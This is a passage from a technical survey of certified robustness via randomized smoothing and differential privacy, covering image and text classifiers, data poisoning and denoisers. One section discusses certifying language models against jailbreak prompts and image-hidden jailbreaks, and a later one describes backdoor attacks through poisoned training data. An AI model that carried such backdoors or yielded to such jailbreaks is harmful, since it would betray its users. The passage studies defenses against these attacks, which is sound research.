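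For the 2-norm, the two groups disagree about whether anything beats Gaussian noise. Zhang and colleagues note that in d dimensions nearly all Gaussian noise lies in a thin shell of radius about σ√d, so almost no noisy copy is close to the original image. They multiply the Gaussian density by ‖z‖₂^(−k), which reduces the radius to about σ√(d − k), and report better certificates than with Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues tested a family of densities that includes this one and found that they did about as well as Gaussian noise but no better.

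*Improving L1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* derives larger certified radii in the 1-norm for the same classifier and the same noise. It uses the fact that an attacked image must still have all its values between 0 and 1.

Another method eliminates the sampling error. It divides the brightness scale into intervals of length 2λ with a random starting point, and the classifier receives only the interval that each pixel value falls into. A change of size c in one value alters its interval with probability c/(2λ). The chance that any interval changes is therefore at most r/(2λ), even if all pixels share the same random starting point. An image with 256 brightness levels has only a limited number of distinct starting points, so a program can try them all and compute the probabilities exactly.

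### A few pixels changed at will

An attacker who repaints a few pixels changes a few records of the database by any amount, as in the original definition of differential privacy. Gaussian noise on the pixels is a poor defense against this attack, because changing k values from black to white produces a perturbation with a 2-norm of √k. A certified radius of 2.0 covers only three such changes.

Levine and Feizi (2020) developed randomized ablation, which hides most of the image instead of adding noise to it. In each run the classifier sees k of the d pixels, chosen at random, and a marker for "hidden" in place of the others. If the attacker changes r pixels, the chance that at least one of them is visible is

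δ = 1 − C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Whenever all the changed pixels are hidden, the classifier receives the same input for x and x + e and returns the same label. The probability of any set of labels can therefore change by at most δ, so ablation is (0, δ)-differentially private, and PixelDP's condition becomes

p_A > p_B + 2δ

For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the top label needs the following lead:

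| Changed pixels | 50 of 1,024 visible | 20 of 1,024 visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.36 |
| 20 | Impossible | 0.66 |

With 50 visible pixels, ablation can certify at most 13 changed pixels, and with 20 it can certify at most 34. The limit is roughly 0.69 d/k for k visible pixels out of d. The condition can't be relaxed without more knowledge of the classifier, which might return the top label for every selection that contains a pixel the attacker will change, and switch to the runner-up for all of these selections after the attack.

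The same procedure would be unacceptable for protecting people's privacy. A hospital that published the complete records of 50 randomly chosen patients out of 1,024 would satisfy the definition of differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.049.

Random replacement is an alternative to hiding. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), the certificates cover inputs with discrete values against 0-norm attacks. Take a black-and-white image in which the noise flips each pixel with probability 0.2, and suppose the attacker changes two pixels. The noisy image matches the original at these two positions with the following probabilities:

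| Matches with the original | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| One | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Neither | 0.04 | 0.64 |

If p_A is 0.99, the worst classifier returns the top label in all of the first two cases and in three quarters of the third. After the attack, the top label still has probability 0.04 + 0.32 + 0.48 = 0.84. With three changed pixels it could fall to 0.48, below one half, so the certificate covers two changed pixels. PixelDP's formula, with ε = ln 4 for each changed pixel, certifies only one.

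Some attackers can change only a few pixels, and each only slightly. Against them, ablation discards more of the image than necessary, and noise on every pixel disturbs many pixels the attacker leaves alone. Scholten and colleagues therefore add noise to a random selection of pixels and leave the rest clean. Suppose each pixel gets Gaussian noise with probability 0.9 and the attacker changes five pixels. All five get noise in 0.9⁵, or 59%, of runs. The certificate assumes the worst case for the other 41%. If p_A is 0.95, it covers any change to five pixels with a 2-norm below 0.35σ, compared with 1.64σ when every pixel gets noise. But about a tenth of the pixels stay clean, so the classifier may tolerate a larger σ. In tests on images and graphs, this method gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than existing methods.

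### The ∞-norm barrier

Dividing a certified 2-norm radius by √d, where d is the number of pixel values, gives a certified ∞-norm radius. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √d is about 388. The radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images becomes 0.0013, or about 0.33 of a brightness step. Ordinary image files store only whole steps, so an attacker with this limit couldn't change one.

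Protection against a change of one step requires a 2-norm radius of 1.52, and eight steps, a common benchmark for small images, requires 12.2. Even with p_A = 0.99, a radius of 12.2 requires noise with a standard deviation more than five times the range from black to white. Smaller images need a smaller radius for the same protection. On CIFAR-10, √d is 55, so a radius of 0.5 corresponds to 2.3 steps.

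Under Gaussian noise, only the 2-norm of the perturbation matters. An attacker who changes each of the d input values by r produces a perturbation with 2-norm r√d, so dividing the certified 2-norm radius by √d gives the largest change per value that the certificate covers. In 2020, three groups published results against the remaining possibility, that a different kind of noise would give a better guarantee.

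The most general result is by Yang and colleagues. They consider smoothing with two properties:

1. If a label has a probability of at least ½ + s for an image x, it has at least ½ for every image within distance R of x.
2. For any two images at distance 1 or more, there is a base classifier that gives some label with probabilities at least ℓ apart.

They prove that if s/ℓ is below a certain constant, R can be at most a constant times

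min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

in the p-norm. For the ∞-norm this is 1/√d, while for the 1-norm and 2-norm it doesn't depend on d. The noise can have any distribution and can even vary arbitrarily from image to image. Gaussian noise already achieves this order of magnitude, so other noise can improve only the constant.

Gaussian noise also shows where the limit comes from. For a change from black to white in a single pixel to remain noticeable, σ can't be much larger than 1. To hide a change of R in each of the d values, σ has to be on the order of R√d. Both conditions can hold only if R is at most on the order of 1/√d.

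The second property is quite demanding in the ∞-norm, although Yang and colleagues call it a very mild assumption. Two images that differ in a single pixel can be at distance 1, and a useful classifier doesn't have to tell them apart. If σ grows in proportion to √d, the noise hides single-pixel differences, but photographs that differ everywhere remain distinguishable. The theorem doesn't exclude this case, which Cohen and colleagues relied on to argue that larger images tolerate more noise. In practice, their ImageNet network had only 44% accuracy at σ = 1.

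Yang and colleagues also describe the other two results. Blum and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, noise that certifies a p-norm radius with p above 2 must have large individual components. This evidence is indirect because it doesn't show that classifiers fail under such noise. Kumar and colleagues proved that certain classes of noise can't certify an ∞-norm radius without a loss that grows with the input dimension d.

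The theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes that the certificate uses only the probability of the correct label under noise. It deals with two labels, but also applies to current methods for more labels because they bound the top label and the runner-up separately. A certificate that uses more information about the base classifier can avoid the limit. Dvijotham and colleagues had proposed one, but it was 100 times slower. Using no noise and building a network whose sensitivity in the ∞-norm is at most 1 also avoids the limit. Such networks have certified about 40% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of eight brightness steps.

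### Words and language models

Attacks on text classifiers often replace a few words with synonyms to change the classifier's label while preserving the meaning for a reader. The natural distance between two sentences of equal length is the number of word positions in which they differ. Sentences that differ in one position are again neighbors in the original sense of differential privacy.

Wang and colleagues (2021) used differential privacy to certify text classifiers against word substitution. They randomize the sentence with the exponential mechanism, a standard tool for choosing privately among several options. It picks each option with probability proportional to exp(εu/(2Δ)), where u scores how well the option fits the input and Δ is the most that changing one word can alter this score. This mechanism satisfies pure differential privacy, so the classifier's expected scores satisfy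 the same stability bound as in PixelDP.

A simpler scheme could put every word in a group of five synonyms, then randomize each word by keeping it with probability 0.6 and replacing it with each of the other four with probability 0.1. If the attacker swaps one word for a synonym, the probability of any randomized sentence changes by a factor of at most 6, so ε is 1.79 per word. With label probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, PixelDP's radius covers one changed word and the radius of Li and colleagues covers two. If all five synonyms were equally likely, ε would be 0 and the attacker could swap any number of words for synonyms without effect, but the classifier could no longer use the differences between synonyms. In both cases, the guarantee covers only substitutions within the listed groups.

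Ablation needs no list of synonyms. If a classifier is given 10 random words of a 100-word text and the attacker rewrites three words of the text, δ, the chance that the classifier is given at least one rewritten word, is 0.27. The top label then needs a lead of 0.55 over the runner-up for the prediction to be certified.

A language model writes a response instead of choosing a label, so a certificate needs a function that scores the response, for example 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for complying. Smoothing then bounds the average score over randomized versions of the prompt. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that most of the deterministic defenses they tested had almost 0% robustness under attacks with full access to the model. For randomized defenses, they derived a tight lower bound on robustness by solving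 a knapsack problem.

Each possible randomized prompt is an item in this problem. Its weight is its probability given the original prompt, and its value is its probability given the attacked prompt. The worst-case model corresponds to the selection of items with total weight p_A and the smallest total value. If scores can be anywhere between 0 and 1, items can be split, and the solution is the same step-by-step filling as in the black-and-white example above. If every score is either 0 or 1, items can't be split, which can make the guarantee slightly stronger.

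*CeTAD* (2025) addresses attacks that hide a jailbreak in an image given to a model that takes both images and text. It defines a distance between harmful and intended responses and uses smoothing to bound how far an attack can move the response. One version adds Gaussian or Laplace noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the image inside the model. As with PixelDP's inner noise layers, a guarantee about embeddings covers changes to the pixels only if the sensitivity of the layers that compute the embeddings is also bounded.

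Certificates of this kind are hard to obtain for prompts because the attacker often controls much of the text. If 20 of a prompt's 120 words come from the attacker, ablation can certify a response only when the model receives at most three words at a time.

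## Why this is not protection against contaminated training data

The certificates described so far protect a finished classifier against changes to its input. They give no protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker alters the training data. The name "differential privacy" can suggest otherwise, because machine learning researchers mostly use it to protect training sets. Both uses rely on the same definition but apply it to different things:

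| | Input-level privacy (PixelDP) | Training-level privacy |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer randomizes | The prediction | The learning algorithm |
| What may change | The features of one test input | A record of the training set |
| What stays nearly the same | The average scores for that input, and so its label | The probability of each possible learned model |
| Which attacker it stops | Someone who slightly alters the test input | Someone who wants to learn about a person in the training set |

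Lecuyer and colleagues write that their training algorithm doesn't make the training data private, and that private learning algorithms don't necessarily produce networks with PixelDP's guarantee.

PixelDP networks train with noise, but this noise is far too weak to hide a training record. It hides changes with a 2-norm of, say, 0.1, whereas replacing a whole ImageNet picture can produce a change of several hundred. The noise also leaves the labels untouched.

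### Neither guarantee implies the other

Suppose a learning algorithm returns the same classifier whatever its training data, so it has perfect training-level privacy, with ε = 0 and δ = 0. The classifier adds up the brightness values of all pixels, which are integers from 0 to 255, and outputs "cat" if the total is even and "dog" if it is odd. But changing any pixel's value by 1 reverses the output, so every image has an adversarial example. With pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1, the perturbation has a 2-norm of about 0.004.

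An algorithm could read the label of the first training record and return a classifier that gives this label to every image. The classifier's scores don't depend on the image, so it has perfect input-level privacy and an infinite certified radius. But anyone who changes that label changes every prediction, so the algorithm has no training-level privacy.

A real PixelDP network can fail in the same way. Suppose an attacker relabels the stop signs in the training set as yield signs. After training, the network's expected scores for a photograph of a stop sign are 0.95 for "yield" and 0.02 for the runner-up. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the robustness condition requires a top score above 0.33, so PixelDP certifies "yield". The certificate is correct because no small change to the photograph will change the prediction, even to "stop".

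Training-level privacy gives some resistance to a few altered records. When δ = 0, group privacy implies that altering k records changes the probability of any prediction by a factor of at most e^(kε). But at ε = 3, a typical value for private image classifiers, this bound allows a factor of about 20 for a single record.

### Privately trained models under attack

The counterexamples show that training-level privacy doesn't guarantee robustness, but it could still help or harm robustness in practice. Researchers have tested this on networks trained with DP-SGD, the standard private training method. At each step, DP-SGD computes a gradient for each record in a random batch and shortens any gradient longer than a clipping bound C. It then sums the gradients and adds Gaussian noise whose standard deviation is C times a fixed noise multiplier. Clipping ensures that one record can change the sum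 by at most C, and the noise hides a change of that size.

The privacy guarantee depends on the noise multiplier, the batch size and the number of steps, but not on the clipping norm C. With a multiplier of 3, raising C from 1 to 10 raises the standard deviation of the noise from 3 to 30. Privacy stays the same because each record can also have ten times the effect. Learning may suffer badly, though, since most gradients may be much shorter than 10.

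Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets (2020), in *Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, compared ordinary and differentially private training on MNIST. With a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1.3, ε was below 5. The private network was 96.5% accurate on clean images, and the ordinary one 99.1%. Under a 40-step gradient attack with an ∞-norm of 0.1, their accuracies fell to 60.9% and 80.4%. Images were also about 16% closer to the nearest decision boundary in the private network, by the paper's estimate. Harmless changes also hurt the private network more. On brightened images, its accuracy was 27.6%, against 96.7% for the ordinary network.

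In one result, however, accuracy under strong single-step attacks leveled off when the clipping bound was 3 or more, at a higher level for larger bounds. Tursynbek and colleagues took this as a sign that privacy and robustness can sometimes go together.

Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found a less encouraging explanation. They trained two kinds of network on MNIST with many combinations of clipping bound and noise, and attacked 1,000 correctly classified images in three ways. One attack follows the gradient, and another, Carlini and Wagner's, searches for the smallest perturbation that works. The third uses no gradients. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves step by step toward the original, checking only the label. The following table shows how often this third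 attack succeeded with a perturbation of size 1, and what size Carlini and Wagner's attack needed to succeed on every image:

| Training | Clipping bound | Noise multiplier | Gradient-free success, LeNet | Gradient-free success, custom network | Size needed, LeNet | Size needed, custom network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 27.5% | 19.1% | 1.21 | 1.20 |
| Private | 1 | 1.3 | 38.5% | 21.6% | 1.06 | 1.37 |
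| Private | 10 | 1.3 | 57.2% | 86.9% | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Private | 10 | 3 | 91.5% | 93.6% | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With a clipping bound of 10 and a multiplier of 2 or 3, the gradient attack on the custom network stalled after about ten steps and never fooled it on all images. But the gradient-free attack succeeded every time with perturbations of size 2. The network was still vulnerable, but the gradient attack had failed to show it because many of the network's gradients were zero and others were about 20 times as large as in an ordinary network. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that the apparent robustness in the earlier experiments probably had the same cause. Their table also shows that a low clipping bound does little harm, and that on the custom network it forced Carlini and Wagner's attack to use larger perturbations.

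Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, argue that the clipping bound and the learning rate explain much of the disagreement. Neither affects the privacy guarantee, and the values that give the best accuracy on clean images can be terrible for robustness. Bu and Zhang took a large network that others had pretrained on ImageNet pictures without labels, and trained only its last layer on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2. They chose the settings once for accuracy and once for robustness, then ran a 20-step gradient attack in the ∞-norm:

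| Training | Settings chosen for | No attack | 2 brightness steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Accuracy | 92.9% | 33.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Private | Robustness | 89.7% | 81.1% | 68.9% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | Accuracy | 94.6% | 59.6% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | Robustness | 94.3% | 79.8% | 53.6% | 8.1% |

Two models with the same privacy guarantee can therefore have accuracies of 69% and practically 0% under the same attack. Researchers often copy settings tuned for accuracy, and those who do will conclude that privacy destroys robustness.

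To explain why private training can help, Bu and Zhang analyze a linear classifier for two classes of points, one more widely spread than the other. In ordinary training, the spread-out class has more influence on the decision boundary, which ends up where accuracy on clean data is highest. A small clipping bound gives every record equal influence, which moves the boundary. They prove that if it moves in the right direction, its new position is optimal against attacks of some particular size. They set the privacy noise to zero in this argument, so the benefit comes from clipping rather than from privacy itself.

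There are reasons not to rely on this benefit. Ordinary training with adversarial examples reached 83.1% accuracy at four brightness steps, higher than any network in the table. The main experiments used only gradient-based attacks, which can miss weaknesses of the kind Boenisch and colleagues found, although such weaknesses are less likely when private training sets only the last, linear layer. When Bu and Zhang trained every layer of two networks to recognize smiles in photographs of faces, a change of two brightness steps reduced accuracy to about 10% in the best case and below 3% in all others, with or without privacy. They hadn't tuned the settings for robustness.

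### Systems with both guarantees

A developer who wants both guarantees has to build in each one. Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*, tried to get both from the same noise. Their system, StoBatch, adds Laplace noise to the training images and to the first hidden layer of an autoencoder, and further noise to the training objective. Each record belongs to one fixed batch and gets its noise only once. Training can therefore go through the data many times without further privacy loss, whereas each step of DP-SGD adds to that loss.

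At prediction time, StoBatch uses the same two amounts of noise for a PixelDP certificate. Suppose that, at a given ε, the noise on the pixels covers perturbations up to size κ and the noise in the hidden layer covers perturbations up to size φ. For a perturbation of size r, the two noisy computations then have privacy parameters of εr/κ and εr/φ. StoBatch multiplies their scores, so the parameters add up, and the sum equals ε at

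r = κφ / (κ + φ)

With κ = 0.3 and φ = 0.6, the certificate covers perturbations up to size 0.2. This is less than either computation would cover alone at the same ε, so combining them is worthwhile only if it separates the labels more clearly.

Under this formula, stronger privacy for the training data also increases the certified radius, as long as the network can still tell the labels apart under the extra noise. Halving the privacy parameter of the training noise doubles the noise's scale, which doubles κ and φ and therefore the certified radius.

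DP-CERT, described in *Augment then Smooth* (Wu, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues, 2023), is simpler. It trains with DP-SGD and then applies Cohen and colleagues' randomized smoothing. Smoothing doesn't use the training set, so by the post-processing property of differential privacy, it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

Smoothing works well only if the network has trained on noisy images, and every noisy copy of a training image contains information about the original. If DP-SGD clipped the gradients of the original and its K noisy copies separately, each to norm C, one record could change the sum by up to (K + 1)C, and the same privacy would require K + 1 times as much noise. DP-CERT averages these gradients before clipping to C, so one record can change the sum by at most C, however many copies there are.

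With ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001, smoothing with σ = 0.25 gave the following results:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy without smoothing | CIFAR-10 certified at 0.25 | MNIST certified at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 9.5% | 83.6% |
| DP-SGD | 89.7% | 3.3% | 88.3% |
| DP-CERT, noisy copies | 87.6% | 41.8% | 95.7% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 87.9% | 44.3% | 96.0% |

On MNIST, the DP-SGD network certified more images than the ordinary one, so private training doesn't always reduce certified accuracy. The networks in the first two rows probably did poorly on CIFAR-10 mainly because they had never trained on noisy images. The comparison doesn't include a network trained on noisy images without privacy, so it doesn't show how much the privacy guarantee reduces certified accuracy.

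Wu and colleagues also looked at how sensitive each MNIST network was near individual test images. Networks trained with DP-SGD had very large gradients at some images, probably because clipping limits what a network can learn from unusual examples. Training on noisy copies made such images rarer, and certified radii were larger for images where the network was less sensitive. Adversarial copies and extra penalty terms helped little, so Wu and colleagues recommend plain Gaussian noise for training from scratch. At a radius of 0.7 on CIFAR-10, DP-CERT certified about 2.5 times as many images as the best earlier private system, and StoBatch certified even fewer. The results for the earlier systems came from another paper, which used different networks.

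### One certificate for training data and test input

Neither StoBatch nor DP-CERT certifies predictions against poisoned training data, because their certificates apply to a network that is already trained. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the test input. For example, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images of one class, so that the network associates it with that class, and later adds the same pattern to an image of something else.

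Two frameworks from 2026 certify predictions against such attacks. They treat the training set and the test image as one input to a randomized computation. Each run trains a network with fresh randomness, adds noise to the test image and returns a label. Two inputs are neighbors if their training sets differ in at most R records and their test images lie within distance r. Noise is added both during training and to the test image, so the composition rules for differential privacy give a single privacy curve for the whole run. The certificate follows from that curve as before, except that p_A is now the probability of the top label over the randomness in both training and the test-image noise.

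As with PixelDP, the certificate is also useful after an attack. If it covers the changes the attacker made to the training set and the image, those changes did not alter the prediction.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines DP-SGD with Gaussian noise on the test image. When the noise multiplier is large relative to the share of records in each batch, a training step behaves much like a Gaussian look. Suppose that each batch includes every record with probability 0.02, the noise multiplier is 5 and training takes 2,500 steps. One added or removed record then has a privacy parameter of μ = 0.02/5 = 0.004 per step. Four records have 0.016, and over all steps this becomes 0.016 · √2500 = 0.8. If the test image has noise with σ = 0.5 and the attacker can change it by 0.3, the second look has μ = 0.6. The combined parameter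 is

μ = √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1

With two labels, the top label must have a probability above Φ(1), or 84%, for the certificate to cover the joint attack. The threshold would be 79% if only the training set could change and 73% if only the test image could.

The framework combines the values of δ(ε) numerically instead of using this approximation. It also treats each combination of added and removed records separately, because a single curve covering all of them would certify less. According to the paper, an earlier certificate for DP-SGD mistakenly didn't account for the larger effect of several altered records on the gradient sum. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, the new analysis of DP-SGD certified more predictions against poisoning than the earlier approach based on the Rényi divergence.

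The framework also covers training methods without DP-SGD. One of these, deep partition aggregation, divides the training set into N parts, trains a network on each and lets the networks vote. R altered records can affect at most R of the N networks, so a randomly chosen network is affected with probability at most R/N. If noise on the test image gives a smallest δ of δ_b(ε), the combination has

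δ(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N) · δ_b(ε)

For 10 altered records, 100 networks, noise of σ = 0.5 and a perturbation of size 0.25, δ_b(0) is 0.20 and the combined δ(0) is 0.28. Under the condition for ε = 0, a lead of 0.56 over the runner-up is enough to certify the top label. Without poisoning, a lead of 0.39 would be enough.

Rose and Oprea protect against an attacker who can alter many training images, but each only slightly. In each run, their method draws k of the n training images at random and adds Gaussian noise to them and to the test image. If the attacker can change each poisoned image by a 2-norm of up to a and the test image by up to b, and the sample contains s poisoned images, the total change measured in standard deviations of the noise is at most

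√(a²s + b²) / σ

The method computes a divergence bound for each possible s and averages these bounds, weighted by how likely each s is.

For example, suppose an attacker changes 1% of the 60,000 MNIST training images and the test image, each by 0.25, and σ is 0.5. If the network trained on all 60,000 images, the total change would be more than 12 standard deviations, and no realistic vote could certify a prediction. If it instead trains on a random sample of 100 images, the sample contains one poisoned image on average. The total variation distance then averages 0.27, so a lead of 0.54 is enough to certify the prediction.

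RAB, an earlier certified defense, adds noise to the whole training set without sampling. Rose and Oprea compared it with their method on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, where the attacker could change each poisoned image and the test image by up to 1.0. RAB certified nothing useful once the attacker could poison more than 0.5% of the training set, while their method still had a certified accuracy of over 45% at 2%.

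The advantage of limiting the size of each change disappears quickly as the limit grows. When the attacker altered only training images in the full MNIST dataset, a limit of 1.0 allowed much larger certified poisoning rates than letting the attacker replace images entirely, but a limit of 2.0 made almost no difference. Against attackers who also change labels, adding random label errors during training helped only on two-class tasks.

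These certificates use privacy theory but don't keep the training data private. Estimating p_A requires many training runs on the same records, and each run adds to the privacy loss. It also takes far more computation than PixelDP, which repeats only the prediction. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 networks for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

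## How well smoothing works now and what its certificates leave out

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at a 2-norm radius of 0.5. The best methods now certify more than 70% using the same formula for the radius. The gain comes from better classifiers and from denoisers, networks that remove most of the noise from an image before it reaches the classifier.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

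Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Later work also trained the classifier to cope with the denoiser's mistakes. Two examples are FT-CADIS, the method in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024), and the method of Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. Certified accuracy at four 2-norm radii was:

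| Dataset | Method | Classifier | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-50 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| ImageNet | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | BEiT-large | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet | FT-CADIS, 2024 | ViT-B/16 | 71.9% | 60.1% | 45.8% | 39.4% |
| ImageNet | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | BEiT-v2 base | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |
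| CIFAR-10 | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | ResNet-110 | 43% | 22% | 14% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | ViT-B/16 | 65.5% | 35.5% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | FT-CADIS, 2024 | ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 39.9% | 23.5% | – |
| CIFAR-10 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | ResNet-110 | 62.8% | 46.6% | – | – |

Each figure is the best among several noise levels, so no single smoothed classifier achieves a whole row. On ImageNet, σ was 0.25 at radius 0.5, 0.5 at radii 1.0 and 1.5, and 1.0 at radius 2.0. The exception is Hedayatnia and colleagues, who also used 0.5 at the smallest radius. On CIFAR-10, σ ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. For comparison, at radius 0.5, Carlini and colleagues list PixelDP at 16% on ImageNet and 2% on CIFAR-10.

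The 2025 figures for ImageNet come from only 100 images, so chance could shift the 64% by about nine percentage points either way. The 2022 and 2024 figures are more reliable because they come from 1,000 images. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), which presents another method, used 500 images. Differences of a few points between these papers could be due to chance, but the rise from 37% to about 60% at a radius of 1.0 is far too large for that.

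### A denoiser in front of the classifier

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with added noise. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced a way to use an existing classifier without retraining it, by putting a separately trained denoiser in front of it. The noise is still Gaussian and added to the pixels, and the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier, so the tight radius applies unchanged. This first version certified only 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, probably because its denoiser wasn't good enough.

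Diffusion models turned out to be much better denoisers. During training, such a model receives images of the form

√α · x + √(1 − α) · Z

where Z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and it learns to recover x. The weight α falls from 1 to 0 as the noise increases. To denoise an image with noise of standard deviation σ, Carlini and colleagues choose the α for which

σ² = (1 − α)/α

and multiply the noisy image by √α. The result has exactly the same form as the model's training images. These models use brightness values from −1 to 1, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1.0, and α is 0.5.

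Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers were more accurate after a single denoising step than after the full sequence of hundreds. They suggest that the first step already uses all the information about x in the noisy image. Every further step adds fresh noise, and the model then has to make up details that may be wrong. (At high noise levels, Shpilevskiy and colleagues later got slightly better results from many steps that keep using the original image.)

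PixelDP's autoencoder played a similar role on ImageNet, but Lecuyer and colleagues added the noise after a convolution, so they had to control that convolution's sensitivity. If the noise is added to the pixels instead, any network can serve as the denoiser.

The denoiser explains only part of the gain. The method of Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 with a vision transformer pretrained on a much larger collection and then trained on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues repeated it with a ResNet-110, also trained on denoised images, and got 69.6%. By contrast, *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) reports that using a different diffusion model made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. The 2019 networks had no extra pretraining data, so the table compares data as well as methods.

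Even a good denoiser makes mistakes. If Z is the actual noise divided by σ and Ẑ is the model's estimate of it, the denoised image is

x + σ(Z − Ẑ)

so the same estimation error does more damage at a higher σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues look for noise that leads to especially confusing denoised images and train the classifier on those. On their 100 ImageNet images, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 was 54% with an untouched classifier, 59% after training on ordinary denoised images and 64% with their method.

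FT-CADIS, by contrast, leaves out most denoised images that the classifier no longer recognizes, because they may no longer show the original object. It also creates adversarial training examples only from images that reliably survive denoising. Without this second filter, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0 fell from 48.1% to 11.2%, which is close to guessing. Hedayatnia and colleagues take only one small step toward harder noise, which may be why their method works without a filter.

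*Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that adding strong noise to unattacked images and then denoising them lowers performance in image classification, segmentation, depth estimation and image retrieval.

### Noise that depends on the image

The ordinary proof works only if σ stays the same when an attacker changes the image. It therefore doesn't cover choosing σ separately for each image, even though the σ that gives the largest certified radius varies a lot between images.

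Suppose a rule sets σ = 1.0 for an image, and the top label then has a probability of 0.9. The usual formula gives a radius of 1.28. If an attacker changes the image by 0.1 and the rule then sets σ = 0.25, the new prediction comes from a different smoothed classifier, which the calculation with σ = 1.0 doesn't cover.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by certifying the choice of σ too. A first network, smoothed with a fixed amount of noise, chooses σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. This choice has a certified radius R_σ of its own, within which no perturbation can change it. A second network, smoothed with the chosen σ, then labels the image with a certified radius R_c. The final radius is

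R = min(R_σ, R_c)

Within this radius σ is constant, so all perturbed images go to the same smoothed classifier and the ordinary proof applies. If the choice of σ is certified up to 0.8 and the label up to 1.2, the prediction is certified up to 0.8. The two failure probabilities add up, so each stage gets half the permitted error. Sun and colleagues also checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean.

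To train the first network, they estimate each training image's certified radius at every σ on the list, using only 100 runs. The network learns to give each σ a weight proportional to e raised to that radius. If the radii are 0, 1.6 and 0, the middle σ gets a weight of 71%. If they are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, so that a wrong choice would hardly matter, it gets only 36%.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy compares as follows:

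| Noise | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Sun and colleagues emphasize that their dual method beats the best earlier method with variable noise by 9% to 17% in relative terms at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. However, a fixed σ of 0.5 does even better at all of these radii, although only the dual method's classifier had extra training. The dual method's advantage is that a single system can also certify some images at a radius of 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. On CIFAR-10, the dual method took 22.6 seconds per image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

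### Certified mistakes

A certificate applies to the image the system receives, which an attacker may already have changed. If the change moves the image well into the region of a wrong label, that label also gets a certificate. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Position* that a certificate does not show whether someone has attacked the image. Their example is a classifier that returns the same label with probability 0.75 for every image, and so certifies every prediction even though most are wrong.

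The certificate is still useful if the attacker's limit is known and the system accepts only predictions certified beyond that limit, as PixelDP does with its required radius. Apart from sampling error, any mistake the system then accepts is one the classifier would also have made on the original image, and developers can measure how common these mistakes are on a labeled test set.

### Changes outside the certified set

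Real attackers don't have to keep the 2-norm small. Changing a 50-by-50-pixel square from black to white in a 224-by-224 color image alters 5% of the picture. That perturbation has a 2-norm of 87, while the largest radius in the tables above is 2.0.

Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker can switch to another norm, such as the ∞-norm, where 2-norm certificates guarantee very little on large images. Researchers have developed certificates for some other attacks, such as changing a few pixels or replacing words, but a developer who uses one of them has to guess what the attacker will do. Cullen and colleagues call for certificates that cover several kinds of change at once, and acknowledge that running several certifications takes more computation.

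### The cost of certifying

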